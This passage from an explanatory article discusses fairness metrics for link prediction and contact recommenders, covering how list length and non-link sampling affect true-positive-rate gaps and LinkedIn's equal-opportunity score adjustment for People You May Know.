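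Some links exist because an earlier model recommended them. LinkedIn reported in *(A Few) Key Lessons Learned Building Recommender Systems For Large-scale Social Networks* (2012) that more than half of its connections came from recommendations. A new model tested on such links is rewarded for making the same predictions as the old one. If the old model rarely recommended people in B to one another, there will be few B–B links for the new model to miss.

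Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, add that LinkedIn observes an outcome only for candidates who appear on someone's screen. They also point out, as Hedden does with the coin example, that groups can have different score distributions among successful candidates even when every score is accurate.

They prefer to test whether candidates with the same score have the same average outcome, which is a form of calibration. They call this "equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates", although it differs from the criterion of Hardt and colleagues. In an old version of LinkedIn's contact recommender, women had better outcomes than men with similar scores, so the model's scores for women were too low. They say that correcting the scores would move men up the rankings, which contradicts this finding. In an old system for job notifications,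 the scores for men were too low instead.

### List length and sampled non-links

The length of the recommendation list limits the TPR. Mattos and colleagues held back 20% of links for testing, or about 86,500 in Pokec-z. MORAL's top 1,000 recommendations were 98% correct on that graph but recovered only about 1% of the test links. On the NBA graph, with about 1,500 test links, 80% precision corresponds to a TPR of about 54%. A TPR gap of 1 point would therefore be about as large as the TPR itself on Pokec-z, but only a small fraction of it on NBA. Oldenburg and colleagues recommend checking several list lengths, especially on small graphs.

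A single list of the best 1,000 pairs in a network also differs from what users see, because a contact recommender makes a separate list for each person. The single list could be fair and still consist mostly of recommendations for a few users.

Non-links don't appear in the TPR formula, but they can take places on the list from true links. Polblogs has 16,714 links and about 729,000 unlinked pairs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a model produces about 33 false recommendations in a test with 3,343 sampled non-links and about 7,300 in a test with every unlinked pair. In a list of fixed length, the extra false positives can displace many true links.

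How researchers choose the non-links also affects what the model learns. If they draw pairs at random from Pokec-z, about 46% of the non-links cross regions, compared with 5% of the links. In a training set with equal numbers of links and non-links, a pair from the same region then has a 64% chance of being a link, and a cross-region pair has about a 10% chance. The model can improve its accuracy by giving cross-region pairs lower scores, which tends to reduce the TPR for cross-region links.

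Oldenburg and colleagues found that the MORAL paper did not specify how to sample non-links. In their own work, they sampled non-links with the same mix of pair types as the links, so that a pair's type alone does not help predict its label. This is a sensible way to isolate other causes of a gap, but a deployed recommender must choose from all unlinked pairs.

### LinkedIn's contact recommendations

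LinkedIn has tested equal opportunity on real users of People You May Know, its contact recommender. The groups were frequent and infrequent users of the site, and the label was whether someone sent the recommended person an invitation. In VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*, a LinkedIn product manager said that optimizing for connections often creates a "rich getting richer" effect, in which active members build strong networks and others lose out.

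Nandy and colleagues at LinkedIn replaced each candidate's score with its percentile among successful recommendations from the same group. If the median successful score is 0.6 for frequent members and 0.4 for infrequent ones, candidates with those scores both move to the 50th percentile. Successful recommendations then have the same distribution of scores in both groups, so the TPRs match at every threshold.

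They also had to correct for position, because people are more likely to invite someone near the top of the list. If the third position attracts half as many invitations as the first for equally good candidates, each invitation from the third position counts twice when they calculate the percentiles. The method assumes that position affects all candidates equally.

For the live test, they learned the adjustment from two weeks of data and applied it to the top 100 candidates in each list. The new score gave 99% of the weight to the adjusted score and 1% to the original. They compared the results with those of the existing system:

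| Change for infrequent members | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent to them | +5.72% | +2.77% |
| Invitations they accepted | +4.85% | +2.26% |

Neither method had a statistically significant effect on these figures for frequent members. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), which summarizes LinkedIn's own account, overall engagement did not fall either. This is good evidence that the adjustment helped less active members with little harm to others. But Nandy and colleagues reported no TPRs from the live test, so we can't tell how much the adjustment narrowed the equal-opportunity gap.

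The adjustment also accounts only for the person being recommended. It could equalize the rates for frequent and infrequent members while still rarely recommending infrequent members to one another. LinkedIn would need to compare rates for each combination of viewer group and candidate group to detect this.

LinkedIn later adopted a broader approach that separates equal treatment by the model from the company's equity goals for its products (*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, 2023).
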